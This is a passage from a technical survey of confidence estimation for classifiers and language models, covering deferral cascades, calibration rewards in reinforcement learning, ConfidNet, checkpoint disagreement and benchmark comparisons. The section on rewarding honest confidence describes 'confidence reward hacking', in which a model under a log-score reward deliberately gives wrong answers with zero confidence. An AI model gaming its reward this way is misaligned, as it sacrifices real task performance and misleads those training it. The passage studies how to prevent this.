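| Cascade, $\alpha=0.9$ | 92.2% | 0.686 | 74.4% | 0.667 |
| Large network alone | 94.1% | – | 77.1% | – |

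On both datasets, cascade accuracy falls as deferral performance improves, so choosing $\alpha$ by deferral performance would select the least accurate cascade.

The 58.4% for CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$ is doubtful. The large network gets only 5.9% of the images wrong, so the small one would have to misclassify more than a third of all images with a confidence of at least 0.7. A low $\alpha$ should prevent this. The figure may be a misprint for 85.4%, which would fit the other values.

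The table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the small network's accuracy, because cascade accuracy also depends on how many images the small network defers. Mitra and colleagues give deferral rates only for $\alpha=0.9$. A separate threshold for each $\alpha$ might narrow the differences. The paper also doesn't report a cascade with the untuned small network. At $\alpha=0.9$ on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning barely improved deferral performance, so an untuned cascade might have done nearly as well.

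### When the large model makes up for lost accuracy

A cascade's accuracy does not fall when the small model loses accuracy only on inputs it defers anyway. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, an untuned small model makes 200 errors. A tuned one makes 300, but its confidence scores separate errors from correct answers much better. The large model is right on 90% of the inputs it receives.

| Deferral rate | Errors the untuned model keeps | Errors the tuned model keeps | Joint accuracy, untuned | Joint accuracy, tuned |
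|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 300 | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 130 | 200 | 86% | 79% |
| 30% | 60 | 10 | 91% | 96% |

At a deferral rate of 30%, the less accurate model makes a better cascade for the same amount of compute. At 10%, it makes more errors than it can defer, and the rest reach the user. Giving up base accuracy therefore makes sense only if the cascade can defer roughly as many inputs as the less accurate model gets wrong. If a phone loses its connection to the large model, it has only the small model's 70% accuracy.

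The large model must also perform well on the inputs deferred to it. Rabanser and colleagues cite work by Jitkrittum and colleagues showing that deferral based on the small model's confidence usually works well but can fail if the large model is a specialist, if labels are noisy or if the inputs change after training.

Mitra and colleagues tested their $\alpha=0.9$ cascades on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise cut deferral performance from 0.686 to about 0.35, and the cascade lost about 19 points of accuracy that the large network could have recovered. On the noisiest CIFAR-100 images, both networks were right less than 10% of the time, so deferring no longer helped.

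In sequences where the images gradually degraded, the small CIFAR-10 network deferred 34 to 39% of them instead of 50.5%, and cascade accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. A cascade thus relies more on its small model's accuracy as conditions get worse, which is a reason not to give up too much of that accuracy when fine-tuning for confidence.

The savings can also be smaller than they appear. Mitra and colleagues report a tenfold cut in energy use on CIFAR-100, but their cascade sent 78.7% of undamaged images to the large network. Skipping the large network for the other 21.3% cannot save 90% of the energy, so much of the reported saving must come from how they ran or measured the models.

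### Gatekeeper on language and vision-language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Rabanser and colleagues apply the loss to each token. The loss is cross-entropy for tokens that match the reference answer, and for the others it pushes the model towards equal probabilities. They measure confidence in a whole answer as the negative average entropy of its token probabilities.

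Gemma's deferral performance improved tenfold on the ARC-Challenge science questions and sevenfold on ARC-Easy. Ideal deferral scores 1, so the untuned model scored at most 0.1 on ARC-Challenge, hardly better than deferring at random. Instructing the model to respond with low confidence or answer "N" when uncertain did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

With PaliGemma, which takes images and text as input, a lower $\alpha$ again improved deferral but reduced accuracy on classification tasks. For image captions, another model scored how well each caption matched a reference, and Gatekeeper raised the correlation between this score and PaliGemma's confidence.

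Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that matching tokens may be too strict for open-ended text. A model that writes "a small dog" where the reference has "a puppy" would be trained to assign low confidence to a correct description. Lost accuracy is also harder to limit in a general-purpose language model, since people may use it for many tasks besides those in the fine-tuning data.

### Rewarding honest confidence

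In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score for its whole answer, so a differently worded answer can still count as correct. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes guessing free. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the Brier score, the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome $c$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

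$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 20% confidence, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

The obvious danger is that the model could answer wrongly on purpose and truthfully state zero confidence, which gives a perfect Brier score. Whether this pays depends on the expected reward for an honest answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the Brier score is lowest on average at $q=p$, and the expected reward is then

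$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This always increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer. The table compares this reward with two alternatives, the second of which replaces the Brier score with the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|
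| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than any uncertain one. With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest answer that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues give a general condition. Let $S(q,c)$ be a proper scoring rule, where lower is better, and let a correct answer earn a bonus $\lambda$. The expected reward at honest confidence changes with $p$ at the rate

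$$\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr]$$

Small changes in $q$ around the honest value have no first-order effect on the expected score, so they can be ignored. Better answers always score higher if the bracket never exceeds $\lambda$. For the Brier score, the bracket is $1-2p$, which is at most 1. For the log score, it is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough for every question. A larger bonus still reduces the problem. At $\lambda=5$, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher only if the best available answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

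Damani and colleagues observed the predicted collapse in a model trained to guess the next draw from a distribution over five options after seeing at most five draws. With the log score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier reward. Training on the Brier score alone also reduced accuracy to zero on a question-answering task. The log score with a correctness bonus caused no collapse on that task, and accuracy was 59.5%. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that such "confidence reward hacking" can arise on practical datasets, and derives conditions for reward schemes that prevent it.

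### What the Brier reward did to accuracy

The proof concerns the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. Damani and colleagues therefore compared the Brier reward with the correctness reward on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on mathematics problems or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested the models on other kinds of question:

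| Model and training task | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, Brier reward | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, Brier reward | Other tasks, correctness reward | Other tasks, Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
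| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Accuracy on the training task fell in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, which alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, so no single drop is convincing. Still, the fact that accuracy fell all four times hints at a small real loss of accuracy. On other tasks, accuracy rose in two cases and fell in two.

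The AUROC columns use the confidence that each model stated in words. Models trained with the correctness reward stated near-certainty for almost every answer, so their stated confidence could not rank answers, though their token probabilities sometimes could. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the Brier-trained model. The Brier-trained model had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar tasks (0.68 against 0.60) and was far better calibrated, with an ECE on HotpotQA of 0.03 against 0.37.

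The largest loss of accuracy occurred when Damani and colleagues added a fine-tuning step before training on mathematics with the Brier reward. They fine-tuned one model on 500 examples in which another model had analysed the uncertainties in a solution. The resulting model's AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss was due to how the model formatted its answers.

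The accuracy loss was clearer in experiments by Ma and colleagues, where Damani and colleagues' reward was one of the two combined methods that reduced accuracy. The benchmarks in those experiments include problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and the form of the reward may explain why accuracy suffers on hard problems. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. If the model correctly states a 10% chance of success, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the correctness reward. At 90%, it is 1.8. The Brier reward thus shifts learning from hard questions to easy ones, as a low payoff does in Deep Gamblers. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards for each question, which would weaken this effect, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

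Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. They also base the confidence target partly on the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question, not just on whether a single attempt is correct. If six of eight attempts succeed, the model learns to state a confidence nearer 75%, a target that varies less by chance.

Training confidence separately from correctness may not be enough to produce good confidence estimates. Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to the confidence and the analysis before it. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suspect the earlier training left a poor starting point.

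*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a combined objective can also work. Its method matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on two Qwen2.5-Math models and prevented the usual decline in calibration.

### How other post-training changes confidence

Training also changes a model's confidence when confidence is not part of the objective. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning). The second learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The third learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on solutions it wrote itself (on-policy distillation).

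Li and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens. They had each version solve every problem many times and took the most common answer, first among all solutions and then among only the most confident 10%. They also checked whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. The averages over four benchmarks were:

| Model | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% | AUROC before reasoning |
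|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 46.4% | 0.594 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% | 54.4% | 0.526 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% | 0.644 |

All three methods raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points, but the trained models' confidence was useful for different purposes. The model trained with reinforcement learning was the least accurate of the three across all solutions, but the most accurate when only the most confident solutions were counted. Choosing a model by overall accuracy would therefore have ruled out the one that gains most from selecting solutions by confidence.

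The same model's confidence was misleading before it began to reason. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.255, so it tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve. The signal still contained information, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.745. Once the model had committed to an approach, its confidence clearly separated right solutions from wrong ones.

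On-policy distillation showed nearly the reverse pattern. Confidence early in a solution was informative, but later in the text it became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Measuring confidence over only the first 60% of each solution raised the accuracy of the confident subset from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from counting all solutions.

Some of these differences are uncertain because the tests are small. The largest gain from filtering the reinforcement-learning model's solutions was on AIME 2025, from 29.3% to 40.7%. That test has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four problems.

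## Confidence estimators added without retraining the classifier

All the training methods so far change the weights that produce the predictions, but a better confidence score can also be computed from a trained classifier without changing it. The predicted class then stays the same for every input, so base accuracy cannot change, and a method cannot raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect, as Model C did. Cattelan and Silva argue that these post-hoc methods should be the baseline for any method that retrains the classifier.

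Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 80% and a post-hoc score raises its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.89. Under the AUGRC formula, its AUGRC falls from 0.0392 to 0.0376. To match this baseline, a retrained classifier would need an AUROC of 0.906 if its accuracy were 79%, but only 0.873 if its accuracy were 81%. A fair test would also apply the post-hoc score to the retrained classifier, because a user can combine retraining with a post-hoc score.

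### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is often high even when the prediction is wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the probability of the correct class instead, called the true-class probability (TCP). If a network gives a photograph of a dog 70% "cat" and 20% "dog", its MSP is 0.7 and its TCP is 0.2. With $K$ classes, a prediction must be right if its TCP is above 1/2 and wrong if its TCP is below $1/K$. Right and wrong predictions can both have values in between, but Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice.

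TCP depends on the label, which is unknown for a new input, so a second network has to estimate TCP. This network, ConfidNet, has five fully connected layers that take the classifier's internal features and output a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues freeze the classifier and train ConfidNet to minimise the squared difference between its output and the TCP of each training image. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later version of the work, reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not help.

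The ideal ConfidNet would still not rank inputs perfectly. Squared error is lowest when the output equals the average TCP over the labels an input might have,

$$\hat c(x)=\sum_k P(k|x)\,p_k(x)$$

ConfidNet learns to predict the true class probability (TCP), the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. This target can rank predictions in the wrong order even when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. An input that is 60% cat and 40% dog then gets an average score of 0.52, while one that is 65% cat, with the rest spread evenly over nine other classes, gets only 0.44, although the prediction "cat" is more likely to be right. A target of 1 for right and 0 for wrong would not have this flaw, because its average is the chance of being right, but it gave worse results on CIFAR-10 and on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. Corbière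 and colleagues suggest that TCP gives ConfidNet more detailed information about each training image, which matters when errors are scarce.

The main measure of failure detection was AUPR-Error. Predictions with confidence below a threshold are flagged as likely errors. As the threshold rises, a curve plots the share of flagged predictions that are wrong against the share of all errors that are flagged. AUPR-Error is the area under that curve, and random confidence scores would give a value equal to the error rate.

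| Dataset and classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR-Error, MSP | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), fully connected | 97.13% | 97.83% | 37.70% | 57.37% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.63% | 98.82% | 35.05% | 45.89% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 93.20% | 93.44% | 48.18% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.53% | 92.12% | 45.36% | 49.94% |
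| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.67% | 86.28% | 71.99% | 73.68% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 84.42% | 85.02% | 48.53% | 50.51% |

ConfidNet improved both AUROC and AUPR-Error in every row, but AUROC rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. The large gains in AUPR-Error on MNIST come from classifiers that make few errors.

Corbière and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the part of the classifier that computes the features, but they did this on a separate copy for ConfidNet and kept the original for classification. If ConfidNet and the classifier had shared an encoder, fine-tuning it would have changed the features reaching the classifier's last layer. This could have changed the classifier's predictions and lowered its accuracy, as ordinary retraining can. The fine-tuned copy raised AUPR-Error by one to two points, but each input has to pass through two encoders.

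### Too few errors to learn from

ConfidNet learns from the classifier's training images, where errors are rare. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 classified 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of the validation images. The training images it misclassified may also be unusual, since the network got them wrong even after seeing their labels many times.

Corbière and colleagues also tried training ConfidNet on images the classifier had never seen, holding out a tenth of the training data. On CIFAR-100, the classifier made about 1,700 errors on the 5,000 held-out images, compared with about 2,000 on the 45,000 it was trained on, but AUPR-Error rose only from 73.68% to 73.85%. On MNIST, the fully connected classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the held-out images contained too few errors to learn from, and AUPR-Error fell from 57.34% to 33.41%. It also fell on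 the other four combinations of dataset and classifier, though by only 0.1 points on CamVid.

A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave less data for training the classifier. Corbière and colleagues rejected that option because it would make the classifier less accurate. A post-hoc method can therefore reduce accuracy indirectly, even though it never changes a prediction. A comparison that ignores this loss favours the post-hoc method, because the retrained classifier could have used the held-out labels for training.

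The number of labelled images needed depends on how much the estimator has to learn. Logit normalisation has one number to tune, and Cattelan and Silva needed no more than one labelled image per class for it. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 images, less than 0.1% of the size of the training set. A tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set is 50 of the 500 images in each class. A tenth of the 917 cervical cell images is about 92, and an accurate classifier would get only a few of them wrong.

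### TCP-alpha and balanced batches

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, changed both the target and the way the second network learns from rare errors. Their target, TCP-alpha, is

$$\text{TCP}_\alpha=\frac{p_y}{p_{\hat y}+\mathbb{1}[\hat y\ne y]\,(p_y+\alpha)}$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\alpha$ is at least 0. Every right prediction gets a target of exactly 1, and every wrong one gets less than $1/(2(1+\alpha))$. For example, if the predicted class has a probability of 0.50 and the correct class 0.45, a plain TCP of 0.45 could also belong to a right prediction. With $\alpha=1/12$, TCP-alpha gives this error 0.44 and any right prediction 1.

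The gap between the targets does not guarantee a gap between the outputs, because the second network still has to predict from the features whether an input is an error. Singh and colleagues therefore also changed the training batches. Their classifier identified 12 ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, in 30-second pieces of concert recordings. It made about one error for every eight right predictions. They put 20 errors in each batch of 64, repeating errors as needed, and gave more weight to errors from classes with few errors. The AUROCs were:

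| Target for the second network | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches and weighting |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 85.1% | 97.4% |
| TCP divided by MSP | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| TCP-alpha | 91.3% | 99.5% |

MSP had an AUROC of 83.6%. Balancing raised the AUROC of plain TCP by 12 points, and then changing the target added only two more points. The exact values of the error targets also seem to matter little. At $\alpha=5$, all errors have targets below 0.083, which is almost the same as labelling them 0, and AUROC was still 96.7%.

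An AUROC of 99.5% is far above anything ConfidNet achieved on images of similar difficulty, and there are reasons to doubt it. The FPR95 values for MSP and the other scores that don't use a second network are all multiples of 0.25%, which fits a test set with 400 errors. The values for the trained networks aren't, so the two groups may have been scored on different data. The second network could also have learned to recognise recordings that the classifier gets wrong, if pieces of the same concert appeared in both the training and the test data.

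The results on a second collection of recordings fit that suspicion. Without further training, TCP-alpha had an AUROC of 62.6% there, compared with 80.6% for MSP. Fine-tuning the second network on 5% of the new collection's labelled training samples raised TCP-alpha's AUROC to 98.2%. Whatever the cause, a trained estimator can fail on new data even when the classifier's own confidence still works. A hospital that buys a new scanner would have to label some new scans before relying on such an estimator.

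### Disagreement among training checkpoints

A classifier's training run also contains information about which inputs are hard. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) introduced a method that saves checkpoints during ordinary training and runs each new input through them. It rejects the input if the checkpoints often disagreed with the final prediction. In its current form, which Rabanser describes, the score for $T$ checkpoints is

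$$g(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k}\mathbb{1}[f_t(x)\ne f_T(x)]$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the class predicted by checkpoint $t$, and a high score means low confidence. Late disagreements count more than early ones. With ten checkpoints and $k=2$, an input on which only the first three checkpoints disagree with the last one gets 0.14. An input on which only the ninth disagrees gets 0.81. Values of $k$ between 1 and 3 worked best.

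Like the correctness ranking loss, the method relies on networks' tendency to learn easy training images early and keep changing their predictions on hard ones. Rabanser found the same pattern on test images. Disagreement with the final prediction fell quickly towards zero for correctly classified images but stayed high for much of the training run for misclassified ones. SWA also uses checkpoints from one run, but it averages their weights, which changes the predictions.

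The first version of the method roughly matched the best abstention training method. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, its error rate was 1.83%, compared with 1.90% for Self-Adaptive Training and 2.78% for MSP. On cats and dogs, Self-Adaptive Training had a slightly lower error rate (0.57% against 0.60%).

Rabanser's 2025 comparison used a ResNet-18 for every method and gave them all the same accuracy at full coverage. Self-Adaptive Training had the improvements that Feng and colleagues recommend, entropy minimisation and MSP as the score. These are the error rates at 70% coverage, in percent, averaged over five runs:

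| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food101 | StanfordCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All methods, full coverage | 7.1 | 24.9 | 18.9 | 22.4 |
| Ordinary training, MSP | 1.4 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Self-Adaptive Training, MSP | 1.0 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Checkpoint disagreement | 0.8 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.6 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Ensemble and disagreement | 0.5 | 11.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

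Checkpoint disagreement beat the retrained classifier on all four datasets and came close to the ensemble or beat it, with a tenth of the ensemble's training. Because the accuracies were matched, the comparison measures only how well each method ranks predictions and excludes any accuracy that Self-Adaptive Training or the ensemble would normally gain.

On CIFAR-100, the Self-Adaptive Training network accepted 36% of its errors at 70% coverage. If that share stayed the same, its base accuracy would have to be about three points higher to match checkpoint disagreement. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, Self-Adaptive Training gained less than one point over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, but adding entropy minimisation gained another five points on StanfordCars. Post-hoc scoring is therefore probably better on CIFAR-100, though retraining could still be better on StanfordCars.

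The main drawbacks are extra storage and slower prediction. Rabanser found that 25 to 50 checkpoints work well, which means running each input through that many networks. Ten are enough for users who reject at most 30 to 50% of inputs. More checkpoints help users who reject more, probably because ten checkpoints agree completely on many easy inputs, leaving their scores tied at zero.

The method also can't be used on a finished model downloaded without its checkpoints. Rabanser warns that the signal weakens if training converges to almost identical networks, and that checkpoints are hard to compare if the training data changed during training.

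### CANARY

CANARY, a method by Shin and Kim, needs only the trained classifier, its training images and a labelled validation set. It measures how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class and combines the result with MSP.

Distances between features are not a good replacement for MSP. Trust Score, for example, compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. In Corbière and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 88.5%, against 91.5% for MSP. Shin and Kim argue that such distances mostly measure how well the classes are separated, which MSP already reflects. However, for a vision transformer with 768 features, MSP responds to small changes along only one direction, and some of the other 767 directions may contain information about errors that MSP misses.

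CANARY looks for that information in four steps:

1. It applies principal component analysis to the features of correctly classified training images. This finds the directions in which they vary most.
2. It removes the top 512 directions from each feature vector. The remainder, called the residual, contains what these main directions do not explain.
3. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
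4. It converts this distance and MSP to percentiles among correctly classified validation images and combines them.

With $s_m$ for the percentile of MSP and $s_r$ for the share of validation images that are at least as unusual as the new one, the final confidence is approximately

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

With $w=0.9$, an image with $s_m=0.50$ and $s_r=0.02$ has a confidence of −1.02. An image with a lower MSP percentile, $s_m=0.40$, but a typical residual, $s_r=0.60$, has a confidence of −0.88 and so ranks higher. Shin and Kim choose $w$ on the validation set, and the best values were between 0.70 and 0.95, so MSP gets most of the weight.

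They tested CANARY on ImageNet classifiers under 77 kinds of change to the test images. Of these, 75 were artificial corruptions, and the other two were a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard and a set of artistic renderings. The averages for three of the classifiers were:

| Classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, CANARY | E-AURC, MSP | E-AURC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 0.0582 | 0.0578 |
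| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% | 0.0614 | 0.0569 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 0.0875 | 0.0780 |

Across five classifiers, CANARY matched or improved on MSP's E-AURC in 382 of 385 tests, and it never lost more than 0.02 points of AUROC. Its gains were consistent but small, with every average AUROC gain in the table below one point.

CANARY's gains were larger where MSP was weaker. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning. On ordinary validation images, MSP had an AUROC of 87.8% with one version and 86.5% with the other. Under the changed conditions, CANARY added 0.08 points with the first version and 0.42 with the second. A user can therefore use a validation set to estimate the benefit before installing CANARY.

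On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY raised AUROC from 79.15% to 79.59% for a ResNet-18 and from 78.71% to 78.82% for a WideResNet. Another distance-based score did better on both (80.07% and 79.96%) but fell well below MSP in some ImageNet tests. CANARY cannot detect an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 other post-hoc scores but not with retrained classifiers, so their results don't show whether post-hoc scoring or retraining works better.

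### The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues

In a benchmark that first appeared in 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. They used six datasets, including tissue images and wildlife camera photographs. They tested the scores on ordinary test images, unseen subtypes of known classes, corrupted images and images from new classes.

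The trained methods were ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a confidence output jointly with the classifier. The post-hoc scores included MSP, the largest logit and the entropy of the class probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the outputs of 50 such runs. Averaging can change the predicted class, so this method does not guarantee the same base accuracy. On ordinary test images, the convolutional networks had these AURCs:

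| Method | Wildlife | BREEDS (ImageNet groups) | Tissue | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.0623 | 0.0082 | 0.0101 | 0.0702 | 0.0056 | 0.0049 |
| MSP, averaged over dropout | 0.0526 | 0.0078 | 0.0069 | 0.0670 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 |
| ConfidNet | 0.1430 | 0.0083 | 0.0050 | 0.0727 | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 0.0958 | 0.0097 | 0.0338 | 0.0913 | 0.0052 | 0.0073 |
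| Deep Gamblers, own score | 0.1010 | 0.0110 | 0.0041 | 0.0898 | 0.0054 | 0.0057 |
| Deep Gamblers, MSP averaged over dropout | 0.0548 | 0.0071 | 0.0043 | 0.0663 | 0.0053 | 0.0046 |

None of the trained scores consistently beat plain MSP. ConfidNet halved AURC on tissue images but more than doubled it on wildlife photographs. Deep Gamblers did best on three of the six datasets when Jaeger and colleagues replaced its abstention score with averaged MSP. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that abstention training helps the classifier more than the selector.

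Whether ConfidNet or dropout performs better depends on the metric. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, in the original paper and in the benchmark. But the dropout networks were more accurate and had the better AURC, so choosing by AUROC alone would have led to more undetected errors on average.

The trained scores had no overall advantage when test conditions changed, either. On tissue images that differed from the training data, ConfidNet had a better AURC than MSP (0.132 against 0.143), but DeVries and Taylor's method (0.282) and Deep Gamblers' own score (0.218) were worse. Scores designed to detect unknown classes did best when the new images were very different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. On most other changes, they did worse than MSP or its dropout average.

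Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP look much worse than it is. Computers usually store softmax probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent any value between about 0.99999994 and 1. A very confident classifier therefore gives many inputs an MSP of exactly 1, so they can't be ranked by confidence. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the test images. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers raised AUROC from 85.85% to 94.90% and cut AURC from 0.0035 to 0.0010, with accuracy unchanged at 98.76%. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers made almost no difference.

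The transformer's gain of nine points requires no training and is about twice what SAM achieved for the ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature before the softmax also reduces the rounding. Researchers should take one of these steps before comparing a new training method with MSP on a very accurate network. Otherwise, the new method's measured advantage may come from reducing rounding error.
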